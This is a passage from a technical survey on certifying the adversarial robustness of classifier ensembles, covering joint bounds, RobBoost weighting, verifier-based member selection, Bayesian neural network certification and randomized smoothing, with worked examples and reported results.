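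Part of this contrast comes from scale. The larger ensemble's unperturbed score is 0.0150, a seventh of the small ensemble's 0.105, and its scores also rise much less under attack. At 2/256, the attack raises the larger ensemble's score by 77% of the bound's rise above the unperturbed score, compared with 66% for the small ensemble. At 4/256 the shares are 58% and 52%. The larger ensemble's bounds are still tighter by this measure, but only somewhat, and its share falls to 40% at 6/256.

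For the Brier score at 2/256, the attack achieves 74% of the rise, nearly the same as for the negative log-likelihood, which makes the small ensemble's 16% look even more unusual.

The improvement probably comes from adversarial training, since extra layers and units normally add slack. But the two ensembles differ in both size and training, and there is no ordinarily trained ensemble of the larger size to compare with. Without separate bounds for the larger ensemble, it's also impossible to say how much joint analysis helped.

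### The CIFAR-10 ensemble

The CIFAR-10 ensemble also has five adversarially trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. They are poor classifiers, with test accuracies between 28.5% and 42.7%. The joint bounds are:

| Score, radius | Linear | ER | LSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, 2/256 | 2.118 | 2.014 | 2.028 |
| NLL, 3/256 | 2.569 | 2.433 | 2.474 |
| NLL, 4/256 | 3.087 | 2.940 | 3.013 |
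| Brier, 2/256 | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Brier, 3/256 | 1.170 | 1.114 | 1.120 |
| Brier, 4/256 | 1.367 | 1.324 | 1.329 |

The unperturbed scores are 1.538 and 0.690. ER gave the tightest bound in every row, but LSE was at least as good on the small MNIST ensemble. The analysis took about 20 seconds per image with linear softmax bounds and 95 seconds with nonlinear ones.

A classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a negative log-likelihood of 2.303 and a Brier score of 0.900. The best Brier bound is above 0.900 at 2/256, and the best bound on the negative log-likelihood passes 2.303 at 3/256. From these radii on, the bounds no longer guarantee that the ensemble does better than this classifier. Without attack values or separate bounds for this ensemble, it is unclear whether the networks are that fragile or the bounds are loose.

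### No newer measurements

There appear to be no newer measurements of this kind, and none on ensembles of full-size image classifiers. In the 2026 verification competition, none of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe covers the averaged probabilities of an ensemble. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, does allow several networks in one problem, which should make such problems easier to pose.

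Recent work on related guarantees measures other things. *CEAR* (2026) uses random noise to certify, with high probability, radii within which an ensemble's label stays fixed. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers changes to training labels instead of inputs. Kovács and colleagues study the failure of individual ensemble members.

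The most closely related paper is *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which derives worst-case guarantees on calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. It also shows that an attack can make confidence scores much less reliable without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained to resist attacks on accuracy. The probabilities therefore need to be measured directly, because accuracy under attack doesn't show whether they are reliable.

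The existing figures also come from a single ensemble per setting. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks trained from different random seeds. Averaging five members may reduce this variation, but nobody has trained several ensembles the same way and compared their slack.

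## Choosing and weighting members for stronger bounds

The methods so far apply to ensembles whose members and weights are already fixed. An ensemble's builder can also choose, weight or train the members to make its bounds stronger. The best choice depends on which bound the builder intends to compute.

### Why separate analysis can't reward diversity

An ensemble is steadier when its members reach their worst cases at different inputs, but analyzing each member separately ignores where those inputs are. In the earlier two-member example, replacing an identical copy with the member that moves in the opposite direction raises the true minimum from 0.500 to 0.690. The separate bound stays at 0.500, so the shared-input gap widens by 0.190.

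Weights have the same problem. For one claim about one input, the separate bound is $\sum_m w_m L_m$, and no weighted average exceeds its largest term. The best weights under separate analysis therefore put everything on a single member. (Over many inputs a mixture can still win, since different members are strong on different inputs.)

Adding the members' linear functions gives a joint bound $B(w)$ that can be higher for a mixture than for any single member, because opposite coefficients cancel. For example, suppose the earlier linear members with coefficients $(3,-4)$ and $(3,4)$ both have a margin of 0.5 at the unperturbed input. Under the maximum norm with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each member's margin can fall to −0.2, so neither has a certificate alone. With weight $w$ on the first member, the joint bound is $0.2 - 0.1\,|4-8w|$, which is positive for every $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75 and equals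 0.2 when the weights are equal.

### RobBoost: weights from a proved margin

Zhang and colleagues were apparently the first to choose an ensemble's weights based on a proved margin. Their algorithm, RobBoost (2019), takes members that are already trained and applies to ensembles that average logits. For each member, training image $i$ and rival class $k$, CROWN computes a linear lower bound on the true class's logit minus the rival's. These bounds give the joint bound $B_{i,k}(w)$ for any weights $w$, without another pass through the networks.

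The obvious target is the verified error, but this moves in jumps as the weights change, which gives a search little guidance. RobBoost minimises a hinge loss instead:

$$\sum_i \sum_{k\neq y_i} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - B_{i,k}(w)\bigr), \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

An image–rival pair adds nothing to the loss if its proved margin is at least 1, and its contribution rises steadily as the margin falls below 1. Every pair without a certificate adds at least 1, so the loss is at least the number of such pairs. The loss is also convex in the weights.

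RobBoost minimises the loss by coordinate descent. It picks a member at random, finds its best weight, rescales the other weights to keep the total at 1, and moves on to another member. Under the maximum norm, the loss is piecewise linear in a single weight, so its minimum lies at 0, at 1 or at a kink. Kinks occur where some pixel's combined coefficient changes sign or where a proved margin reaches 1. The algorithm sorts the kinks and goes through them in order, updating the slope at each one. Two or three rounds were enough in the experiments, although coordinate descent can miss the best weights because the loss isn't smooth.

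To shorten the sweep, RobBoost leaves out the data on which all members have positive margins, and also the data on which all have negative margins, on the grounds that no ensemble can help there. The second omission is a mistake for joint bounds. In the example above, both members had a bound of −0.2 and their equal mixture had 0.2. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, this step threw away 14.11% of the training data. (The paper calls these percentages of examples, but they must count image–rival pairs. If every member certified 56.23% of the images, as the paper's figure would then mean, the equally weighted ensemble couldn't have its reported verified error of 74.95% on them.)

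### The scale of the logits is a hidden weight

Multiplying all of one member's logits by 10 changes neither its predicted labels nor its certified radius, but gives it ten times as much influence on the averaged logits. Members with equal weights can therefore have very unequal influence on the ensemble. To correct for this, RobBoost divides each member's logits by $Z_m$, the average constant term in that member's linear bounds over all training images and rival classes, so the weight on the raw logits is $w_m/Z_m$.

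The scale of members' logits also affects averaged probabilities, though less than it affects averaged logits. If two members of a two-class ensemble have lower bounds of 1 and −0.5 on their logit differences, the average bound is 0.25, which certifies class 1. Multiplying the second member's logits by 4 changes its bound to −2 and the average to −0.5, so the certificate is lost even though neither member's label has changed on any input. Under probability averaging, the same change lowers the bound from 0.554 to 0.425, which also loses the certificate. But the averaged probability bound can't fall below 0.366, however much the second member's logits are scaled up.

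Each member of a probability-averaging ensemble has two adjustable numbers, its weight and its temperature. The averaged probability is linear in the weights, so one can use RobBoost's loss to set them, given linear bounds on the probability margins. Temperature is applied inside the softmax, so changing a member's temperature requires computing new softmax bounds for that member.

### What the weighting gained

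Zhang and colleagues trained 12 networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, with different architectures, using a certified training method at each radius. The table gives verified errors on test images.

| Images and radius | Equal weights | RobBoost | Size of members used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.56% | 4.47% | 5.3 of 9.1 MB |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 13.66% | 12.58% | 7.4 of 9.1 MB |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 38.60% | 36.61% | 5.7 of 9.1 MB |
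| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.68% | 49.51% | 6.1 of 10.0 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.50% | 74.27% | 5.6 of 10.0 MB |

For MNIST at 0.3, the paper's introduction gives 36% and 34% instead, but the improvement is about two percentage points either way. RobBoost also shrank the ensembles by giving some members a weight of zero, so in practice it selects members as well as weighting them.

Accuracy on unperturbed images also improved, but the evidence is weak. On MNIST at 0.3, the unperturbed error fell from 11.33% to 9.77%. All the unperturbed errors in this comparison are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they were measured on only 256 images, so the improvement would amount to four images.

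The gains nearly vanished when the members were similar. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, each network had a verified error of about 55%, and equal weights and RobBoost both gave 53.61%. On MNIST at 0.3, the best member's verified error was 42.98%. Equal weights raised it to 43.94%, while RobBoost lowered it to 42.84%, a 0.14-point improvement that hardly justifies running five networks instead of one.

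RobBoost itself requires little computation. Computing the linear bounds takes about as long as one pass of certified training over the data, while training a member takes 100 to 200 such passes. Finding the weights then takes an hour or two.

### Choosing a different member for every input

An ensemble can't exploit its members' strengths on different inputs by returning the answer of whichever member has a certificate, because this invalidates the proof. Mangal and colleagues studied cascades, which try the members in a fixed order and return the label of the first one with a certificate at the given input.

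Suppose that at $x$ the first member has no certificate and the second certifies class 1. At a nearby $x'$, the first member may certify class 2, which switches the cascade's label. The cascade's certificate is therefore unsound even though each member's is sound, because the input determines which member answers. Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found such label changes for up to 88% of the images that a cascade had correctly classified and certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% on its test set, but its accuracy under the attack was 11%. Weights like RobBoost's avoid this problem because they are the same for every input.

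### Selecting members with a verifier

*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* leaves the weights equal and chooses the members:

1. Train ten networks, and collect 200 validation images that all ten classify correctly.
2. Pick any five networks as the initial ensemble.
3. For each pair of members and each image, ask a verifier whether some single perturbed image makes both members wrong. If so, the pair has a mutual error there, even if the two wrong labels differ.
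4. Give each member a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus the average share of images on which it has a mutual error with another member.
5. Replace a low-scoring member with the outside network that scores highest alongside the remaining four, provided that its score is higher.
6. Repeat until no swap helps.

Each swap strictly reduces the total number of mutual errors, so the procedure has to end.

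Each MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. The five members form ten pairs, and checking each pair on 200 images at six radii from 0.01 to 0.06 took 12,000 queries. Most finished in a few seconds, and about 1% reached the two-hour time limit. When the verifier handled all five members at once, 35% of the queries were still unfinished after 24 hours, although the whole ensemble had only 150 hidden ReLUs.

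At a radius of 0.02, the member of the first ensemble with the lowest uniqueness score (88.4%) was also the most accurate of the five, so accuracy did not show which member to drop. An outside network scored 97.9% in its place. The paper plots a marked rise in robust accuracy on 200 random test images after this swap but does not state the values. The new ensemble was provably robust on nearly every image where the old one was. Swapping a unique member of the second ensemble for a less unique network lowered robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points throughout.

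On MNIST, all 200 selection images showed the digit zero, but robustness also improved on other digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, selecting on coats improved robustness on coats but not reliably on other garments. The selection images should therefore cover all the classes.

Attacks were a poor substitute for the verifier. In 108,000 queries over both data sets, the verifier found 49,978 mutual errors and the best of three purpose-built gradient attacks found 27,703. The two MNIST ensembles had average uniqueness of 83.1% and 92.5% when measured with the attack, but 55% and 77% with the verifier, so measuring with the attack missed much of the difference between the ensembles. Even the verifier's counts may be too low because, to save time, each query checked only whether the runner-up class could overtake the correct one, and a mutual error can also involve a third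 class.

### From mutual errors to averaged probabilities

Mutual errors are defined by the members' labels, so ruling them out helps voting more than averaging. If a verifier rules out every mutual error in a region, at most one member is wrong at any input, so a majority vote of three or more members stays correct. Averaging can still give the wrong label, as in the earlier example where one very confident member outweighed two others and changed the ensemble's label while the vote stayed the same.

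Pairwise analysis can be adapted to averages. An ensemble's average equals the mean of its pairs' averages, so if $L_{ij}$ is a sound lower bound on the average of members $i$ and $j$ at a shared input, then

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{f_i(x)+f_j(x)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} L_{ij}.$$

With exact bounds, this pairwise bound lies between the separate bound and the fully joint one. For the earlier ensemble of five members with 20 unstable ReLUs each, the ten pairs involve at most $10\times 2^{40}$ final cases, or about $10^{13}$, instead of $2^{100}$. The amount by which $L_{ij}$ exceeds the average of the two members' own minima also measures how well they complement each other, more finely than a yes-or-no test for mutual error.

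### When an ensemble's guarantee beats its members'

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, asked when averaging strengthens a guarantee and when it weakens one. The simplest version of their analysis starts from a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much any class's probability can change per unit of distance. If the top class leads the runner-up by $r$ at the unperturbed input, the label is fixed within a distance of $r/(2L)$. Averaging doesn't increase the constant. *Boosting Certified $\ell_\infty$ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) proves this for members with a constant of 1 under the maximum norm, and the triangle inequality extends it to other norms and constants. If all members have the same constant, everything depends on the lead. Four pairs of members with three classes show what can happen:

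| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Members' leads | Ensemble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top two classes | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Same top class, different runners-up | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Top two classes reversed | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 |
| Different top classes, same runner-up | 0.52, 0.48, 0 | 0, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.22 |

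If the members agree on the top two classes, the ensemble's lead is the average of theirs, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. If they agree only on the top class, the ensemble's lead is still at least the smallest member's, but it can exceed the largest because different runners-up split the remaining probability. If they disagree on the top class, some choice of weights always produces a tie and a certified radius of zero. In the last row, the ensemble confidently picks a class that neither member ranks first.

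Petrov and colleagues also limit the possible gain. With $K$ classes and a best member's lead of $r$, no ensemble has a lead above

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2}\cdot\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, averaging cannot produce a larger lead than the best member's. With ten, it can raise a best lead of 0.2 to at most 0.556 and one of 0.9 to at most 0.944, so it can help weak members far more than strong ones. In 1,000 random ensembles with four classes and equal weights, most had a smaller lead than their best member, and about half had a smaller lead than their worst. Random probabilities disagree on the top class far more often than trained networks do, but the real ensembles in the paper also had smaller certificates than their individual members on more than half of the inputs.

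Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They use the gradients of the members' probability margins at the unperturbed input $x_0$. Let $f_m$ be member $m$'s probability margin over a given rival, and let $\beta$ limit how fast the gradient of any class's probability can change. With weights that sum to one, the label is fixed within a Euclidean distance $r$ if, for every rival,

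$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_m w_m \nabla f_m(x_0)\Bigr\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac1r\sum_m w_m f_m(x_0) \;-\; \beta r .$$

If one replaces $-\beta r$ with $+\beta r$, the condition becomes necessary instead of sufficient. For linear members $\beta$ is zero, the two conditions coincide, and the result is the dual-norm formula. The ensemble gains when the members have large margins and their gradients point in different directions. If two nearly linear members have equal margins, the same certified radius and an angle $\theta$ between their gradients, the ensemble's radius is larger by a factor of

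$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\cos\theta}},$$

which is 1 for parallel gradients and 1.41 for gradients at right angles.

### Testing the conditions on two members

The example with logit differences $1+x$ and $1-x$ shows why the two papers seem to disagree. At $x = 0$, both members have a probability margin of 0.462, and their gradients are 0.393 and −0.393. The largest possible $\beta$ for a sigmoid is 0.096. With these values, the condition of Yang and colleagues certifies each member alone up to a distance of 0.95, close to the true distance of 1. It certifies the ensemble up to 2.19 because the gradients cancel, although the ensemble's label never changes.

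An ordinary Lipschitz constant does not capture this. Each member's margin can change by up to 0.5 per unit in either direction, so averaging the members' constants also gives 0.5 for the ensemble. On the region from −1 to 1, this constant proves only that the ensemble's probability stays above 0.481, although the true minimum is 0.690.

Petrov and colleagues also use S-Lipschitzness, a finer property that keeps the whole set of possible gradients instead of just the largest size. On this region, member A's gradient lies between 0.21 and 0.5, and member B's between −0.5 and −0.21. Averaging the sets gives a range of −0.145 to 0.145, which proves a probability of at least 0.659. Their general theorem therefore captures cancellation when each member's gradients keep a consistent direction. Their pessimistic limits come from further assuming that the members' gradient sets are either all equal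 or symmetric, and under either assumption the bound cannot reflect cancellation. They acknowledge that methods not based on Lipschitz constants may certify more.

The optimistic result also has a weakness, because it requires a finite $\beta$. ReLU networks don't have one, since their gradients jump at every kink, so Yang and colleagues have to smooth their networks with random noise first. Without smoothing, one needs joint analysis to find out how much cancellation remains across the whole region.

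*The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) chooses an ensemble's weights using its Lipschitz constant near the input. These weights have the same limitation as the example unless the constant is computed for the combined function, because averaging the members' separate constants ignores cancellation between members.

### Training members to differ

Several training methods try to create diversity directly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains members to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes, which matches the second row of the table above. Another approach, summarised in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), penalises pairs of members whose gradients point the same way, on the hypothesis that such members share more adversarial inputs. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* notes that early work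 on diverse ensembles tested them only with attacks.

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes an ideal in which no small perturbation lowers every member's confidence at once. By Gordan's theorem, this holds exactly when some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the members' gradients zero. A zero sum is also the best case in the condition of Yang and colleagues, but the weights here need not be equal. Most image classifiers will not reach this ideal, because five gradients with 3,072 entries each will almost never cancel exactly. The average of five gradients of equal length at right angles to each other would still have 45% of that length.

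The gradients of trained networks seem to be far from orthogonal to each other. Yang and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 using randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold with high probability. At a Euclidean radius of 1.5, a single adversarially trained network reached 21.9% and an equal average of three reached 24.2%. By interpolation, the single network reaches 24.2% at a radius of about 1.41, so averaging increased the radius at that accuracy by about 6%. Averaging three nearly linear members with equal margins and orthogonal gradients would increase it by 73%.

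Diversity-Regularized Training adds two penalties for each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, which is smaller when the gradients are short or point in opposing directions. The second grows as the margins shrink. The method raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 24.2% to 30.3%. At large radii, adapted versions of the earlier diversity methods scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

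On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the trade-off was less favourable. Certified accuracy at radius 2 rose from 28.2% to 30.4%, but accuracy without perturbation fell from 55.2% to 49.8%. Yang and colleagues call their training method lightweight, but *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) objects that it takes members already trained for 150 epochs (passes over the data), trains them for another 150, and needs extra memory for the gradients.

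### Certified training of the members

Certified training reduces the slack inside each member of an ensemble. It also narrows the members' proved ranges, which limit the shared-input gap.

In a variant of RobBoost, Zhang and colleagues train the members one after another, keeping the earlier ones frozen and computing the loss from the joint bound of the ensemble so far. Each new member can then learn coefficients that offset the weaknesses of the others. With five members, verified error on MNIST at 0.3 fell from 39.8% to 34.6%, lower than the 36.61% from weighting 12 already trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it fell from 51.18% to 49.55%, about the same as the 49.51% from weighting. Most of the reduction came from the first two or three members.

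Better training of single networks has since raised certified accuracy more than weighting did. The standard-width CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 verification competition have certified accuracies of 66.0% at 2/255 and 35.5% at 8/255, while RobBoost's 2019 ensembles reached 50.5% and 25.7%. Part of the difference comes from the verifiers, since α,β-CROWN could search at length while RobBoost used a single relaxation. But weighting improved the 2019 ensemble by only about two points at 2/255, so with limited resources it probably makes sense to improve the members before tuning their weights.

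It is also worth training a few spare members, because some will be much easier to certify than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports this variation between random seeds. One should choose members on validation images and report the bounds on separate test images, because the best candidate's validation score will be partly luck.

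## Averages over random networks or random noise

Some classifiers average over infinitely many networks, or over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A proof can't bound these terms one by one, so it has to group them or use a property of the whole average.

### Networks with random weights

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution $q$ over its weights $w$, the posterior, which describes the values that remain plausible after training. Its prediction is an average over this distribution:

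$$\bar p_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\bigl[p_k^{w}(x)\bigr],$$

where $p_k^w(x)$ is the softmax probability from the network with weights $w$.

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible, so training approximates it. Some methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, produce a finite set of networks. This set is an ordinary ensemble, so the earlier methods apply. Variational inference usually fits a separate normal distribution to each weight, so the average is over infinitely many networks. A deployed system may draw 50 networks from this distribution and keep them. Those 50 networks are also an ordinary ensemble, and a bound on the average over the whole distribution doesn't apply to their average.

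### Covering the distribution with weight boxes

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the infinite average by dividing up the weights. A weight box $J_i$ gives every weight an interval, and its mass $P(J_i)$ is the probability that a random draw of the weights falls inside it. Take several boxes that don't overlap. Suppose that every network in $J_i$ gives class $k$ a probability between $L_i$ and $U_i$ at every input in the region. For networks outside the boxes, we know only that the probability is between 0 and 1. Splitting the average into these groups gives

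$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,L_i \;\le\; \bar p_k(x) \;\le\; \sum_i P(J_i)\,U_i + 1 - \sum_i P(J_i).$$

If the boxes hold 0.9 of the mass and the output probability is at least 0.8 throughout them, the average is at least $0.9\times0.8 = 0.72$. If the output probability is also at most 0.95 throughout the boxes, the average is at most $0.9\times0.95 + 0.1\times1 = 0.955$.

To find $L_i$ and $U_i$, a verifier extends interval or linear bounds to weights that vary along with the input. For example, a weight in $[1, 2]$ times a hidden value in $[3, 4]$ lies in $[3, 8]$. If the weights are independent, the mass of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval. Wicker and colleagues centre the boxes on randomly drawn weights, so the calculation must correct for any overlap. Counting the same box twice, with mass 0.6 and a guarantee of 0.8, would give an invalid lower bound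 of 0.96 on the average instead of 0.48.

The bound holds with certainty, even though the boxes are drawn at random. It can still be loose, because it uses a separate worst input for each box, while the actual average uses the same input for all of them.

The earlier paper *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe at every input in the region. If "safe" means giving the class a probability above $a$, multiplying $a$ by the probability of safety gives a lower bound on the average. The calculation above uses $a = 0.8$ and a probability of safety of 0.9. A high average does not imply a high probability of safety, because the average can stay high even if every network is unsafe at some input.

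In 2023, Wicker and colleagues applied weight boxes to a network with 471,000 parameters that distinguishes speed limit signs from warning signs. For one speed limit sign, they proved that the averaged probability of the correct class is at least 0.81 when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. They also proved that the network's confidence on a nonsense sign is at most 0.75. They needed adversarial training to get useful bounds on networks of this size.

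The main weakness is that a box of fixed width holds less of the probability mass as the number of weights grows. A box that extends two standard deviations either way for each of 100 independent weights holds less than 1% of the mass. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) notes that small boxes in high dimensions can give minuscule lower bounds on the probability of safety. It therefore uses gradients to expand each box furthest in the directions where the networks stay safe.

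Larger boxes hold more probability mass but give looser output bounds. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, with independent weights of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of 1, because the random weights mostly cancel. For a box with equal intervals to hold 0.9 of the mass, each weight's interval must extend from −0.328 to 0.328. The box includes the cases where all the weights are at the same end of their intervals, so it allows sums from −32.8 to 32.8.

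### BNN-DP: averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid this worst case by averaging over the weights before looking for the worst input. They assume that the weights of different layers are independent, as variational inference usually does. Let $W_j$ be the random weights that act on layer $j$, with layer 0 the input and layer $H$ the last hidden layer. Leaving out the biases, define

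$$V_H(h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{softmax}_k(W_H h)\bigr], \qquad V_{j-1}(h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_j(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{j-1} h))\bigr].$$

Each $V_j(h)$ is the average final probability when layer $j$ has the values $h$, and $V_0(x)$ is the average we want. BNN-DP works backwards from the output, replacing each $V_j$ with simpler functions that bound it from below and above.

With normal weights, the input of a ReLU is also normal for any fixed $h$. If its mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $s$, the average output has a closed formula:

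$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/(2s^2)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the unit with 100 weights, this gives 0.399, whereas the weight box allows anything from 0 to 32.8. The formula is convex in $h$, so a tangent plane gives a sound linear lower bound. Normal distributions have no finite limits, so BNN-DP uses one set of linear functions on a box of likely hidden values and cruder bounds outside it.

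For softmax, BNN-DP also finds a box of logits that holds most of the probability, then uses the constant softmax bounds inside the box and 0 or 1 as the bound outside it. This is the same argument as for the weight box, but with ten dimensions for ten classes instead of thousands or millions of dimensions. The input remains a variable until the end, so all the random networks share it. For a finite set of networks, the method reduces to bounding their average with linear functions, as in joint analysis.

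Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues that cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior, so the older method's bounds aren't guaranteed to hold for the average over the full posterior. The table shows the average certified radius for MNIST under the maximum norm.

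| Hidden layers and units per layer | BNN-DP | Older method, cut at 3 | Older method, cut at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0090 |
| 1 layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 | 0.0070 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| 3 layers of 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

BNN-DP took 15 seconds on average, while the older method took more than 800. The paper's main claim, that its bounds are up to four orders of magnitude tighter, comes from regression. For a robot-arm task and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the proved output interval was 0.97 wide with BNN-DP and 2,716 wide with the older method's cut at three.

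On convolutional networks, the older method certified slightly larger radii, but only for its truncated posterior. Neither method certified a radius above 0.00122 on these networks, which is less than a third of one brightness level.

### Sampling the weights and the inputs

Sampling is faster and often gives narrower intervals, but it can change what is guaranteed. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its sampling method with BNN-DP on MNIST. Both methods bound the highest probability given to a wrong class minus the probability given to the correct class, a difference that ranges from −1 to 1. BNN-DP took 25 seconds and gave an interval 1.572 wide. Sampling took 4 seconds and 9,835 samples to give an interval 0.1 wide, which holds with 95% confidence.

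However, their method draws the inputs at random as well as the weights, so its narrow interval describes an average over perturbations in the region, not the worst one. If one perturbation in a million changes the label, 9,835 samples will probably miss it. The width of 0.1 was also a setting that determined the number of samples, so the comparison doesn't show that BNN-DP's worst-case bound could have been that narrow.

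### Averaging over noise on the input

Randomized smoothing uses sampling and still covers the worst input. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$g_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[p_k(x+\delta)\bigr].$$

The smoothed probability $g_k$ changes slowly whatever the underlying network does, as *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks on graph classifiers, explains. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from heavily overlapping distributions, so their averages can't differ much. In Euclidean distance, the exact limit is

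$$g_k(x+\Delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(g_k(x)\bigr) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed probability at $x$ is at least 0.8, and the input moves by 0.25. In the worst case, the function being averaged, whose values lie between 0 and 1, equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement and 0 on the other, and the input moves towards the zeros. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.842$, this boundary is $0.842 \times 0.5 = 0.421$ from $x$. After the move, the input is 0.171 from the boundary, or 0.342 standard deviations, so the smoothed probability is at least $\Phi(0.342) = 0.634$.

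The label certificate follows from the same argument. If the top class has a smoothed probability of at least $p_A$ and every rival has at most $p_B$, the label is fixed within

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr).$$

With $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.2$, this radius is 0.421.

These distances are Euclidean, so small changes across an image's many input values add up. Changing every input value of a CIFAR image by 1.15/255 moves the image by 0.25. Covering the usual maximum-norm radius of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

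### Smoothing an averaged ensemble

The argument requires only a function with values between 0 and 1, so it applies directly to an ensemble's averaged probability. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, show that the order of averaging doesn't matter:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\Bigl[\sum_m w_m p_k^{(m)}(x+\delta)\Bigr] = \sum_m w_m\,g_k^{(m)}(x).$$

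One can therefore smooth the ensemble or average the smoothed members, with the same result. Bounding the average directly doesn't use the members' separate minima, which may occur at different inputs, so the bound has no shared-input gap.

Even so, averaging the members' separate bounds never gives a looser bound here than the direct one, because the formula is convex in the smoothed probability. Suppose two members have smoothed probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, which average to 0.80. At distance 0.25 with noise 0.5, the direct bound is 0.634. The members' own bounds are 0.874 and 0.454, which average to 0.664. Separate bounds need no extra network evaluations, since sampling the ensemble already runs every member on every noisy copy, but each member's estimate needs its own allowance for sampling error.

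Neither version accounts for members whose changes offset each other, because the formula uses only the smoothed probabilities at $x$, not the directions in which the members' outputs change. In the earlier example with logit differences $1+x$ and $1-x$, noise with standard deviation 0.5 gives the ensemble a smoothed probability of 0.72 at $x = 0$. The smoothed probability at $x = 1$ is 0.69, but the smoothing formula gives a lower bound of only 0.08 at that distance.

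### The price of a smoothed guarantee

The exact smoothed probability is usually out of reach for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate from random samples. With $N$ independent noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true average is no lower than the sample average minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

With $N = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this allowance is 0.006, so a sample average of 0.806 is enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that the smoothed probability is at least 0.8. With only 100 samples, the allowance would be 0.186. The confidence applies to each input separately, so on average one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

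The number of samples also limits the largest radius that can be certified. Many certificates count how often the network picks a label instead of averaging its probabilities. Even if the network picks the same label on all 100,000 noisy copies, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on that label's probability is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed $3.81\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius is about 0.95, however robust the network is.

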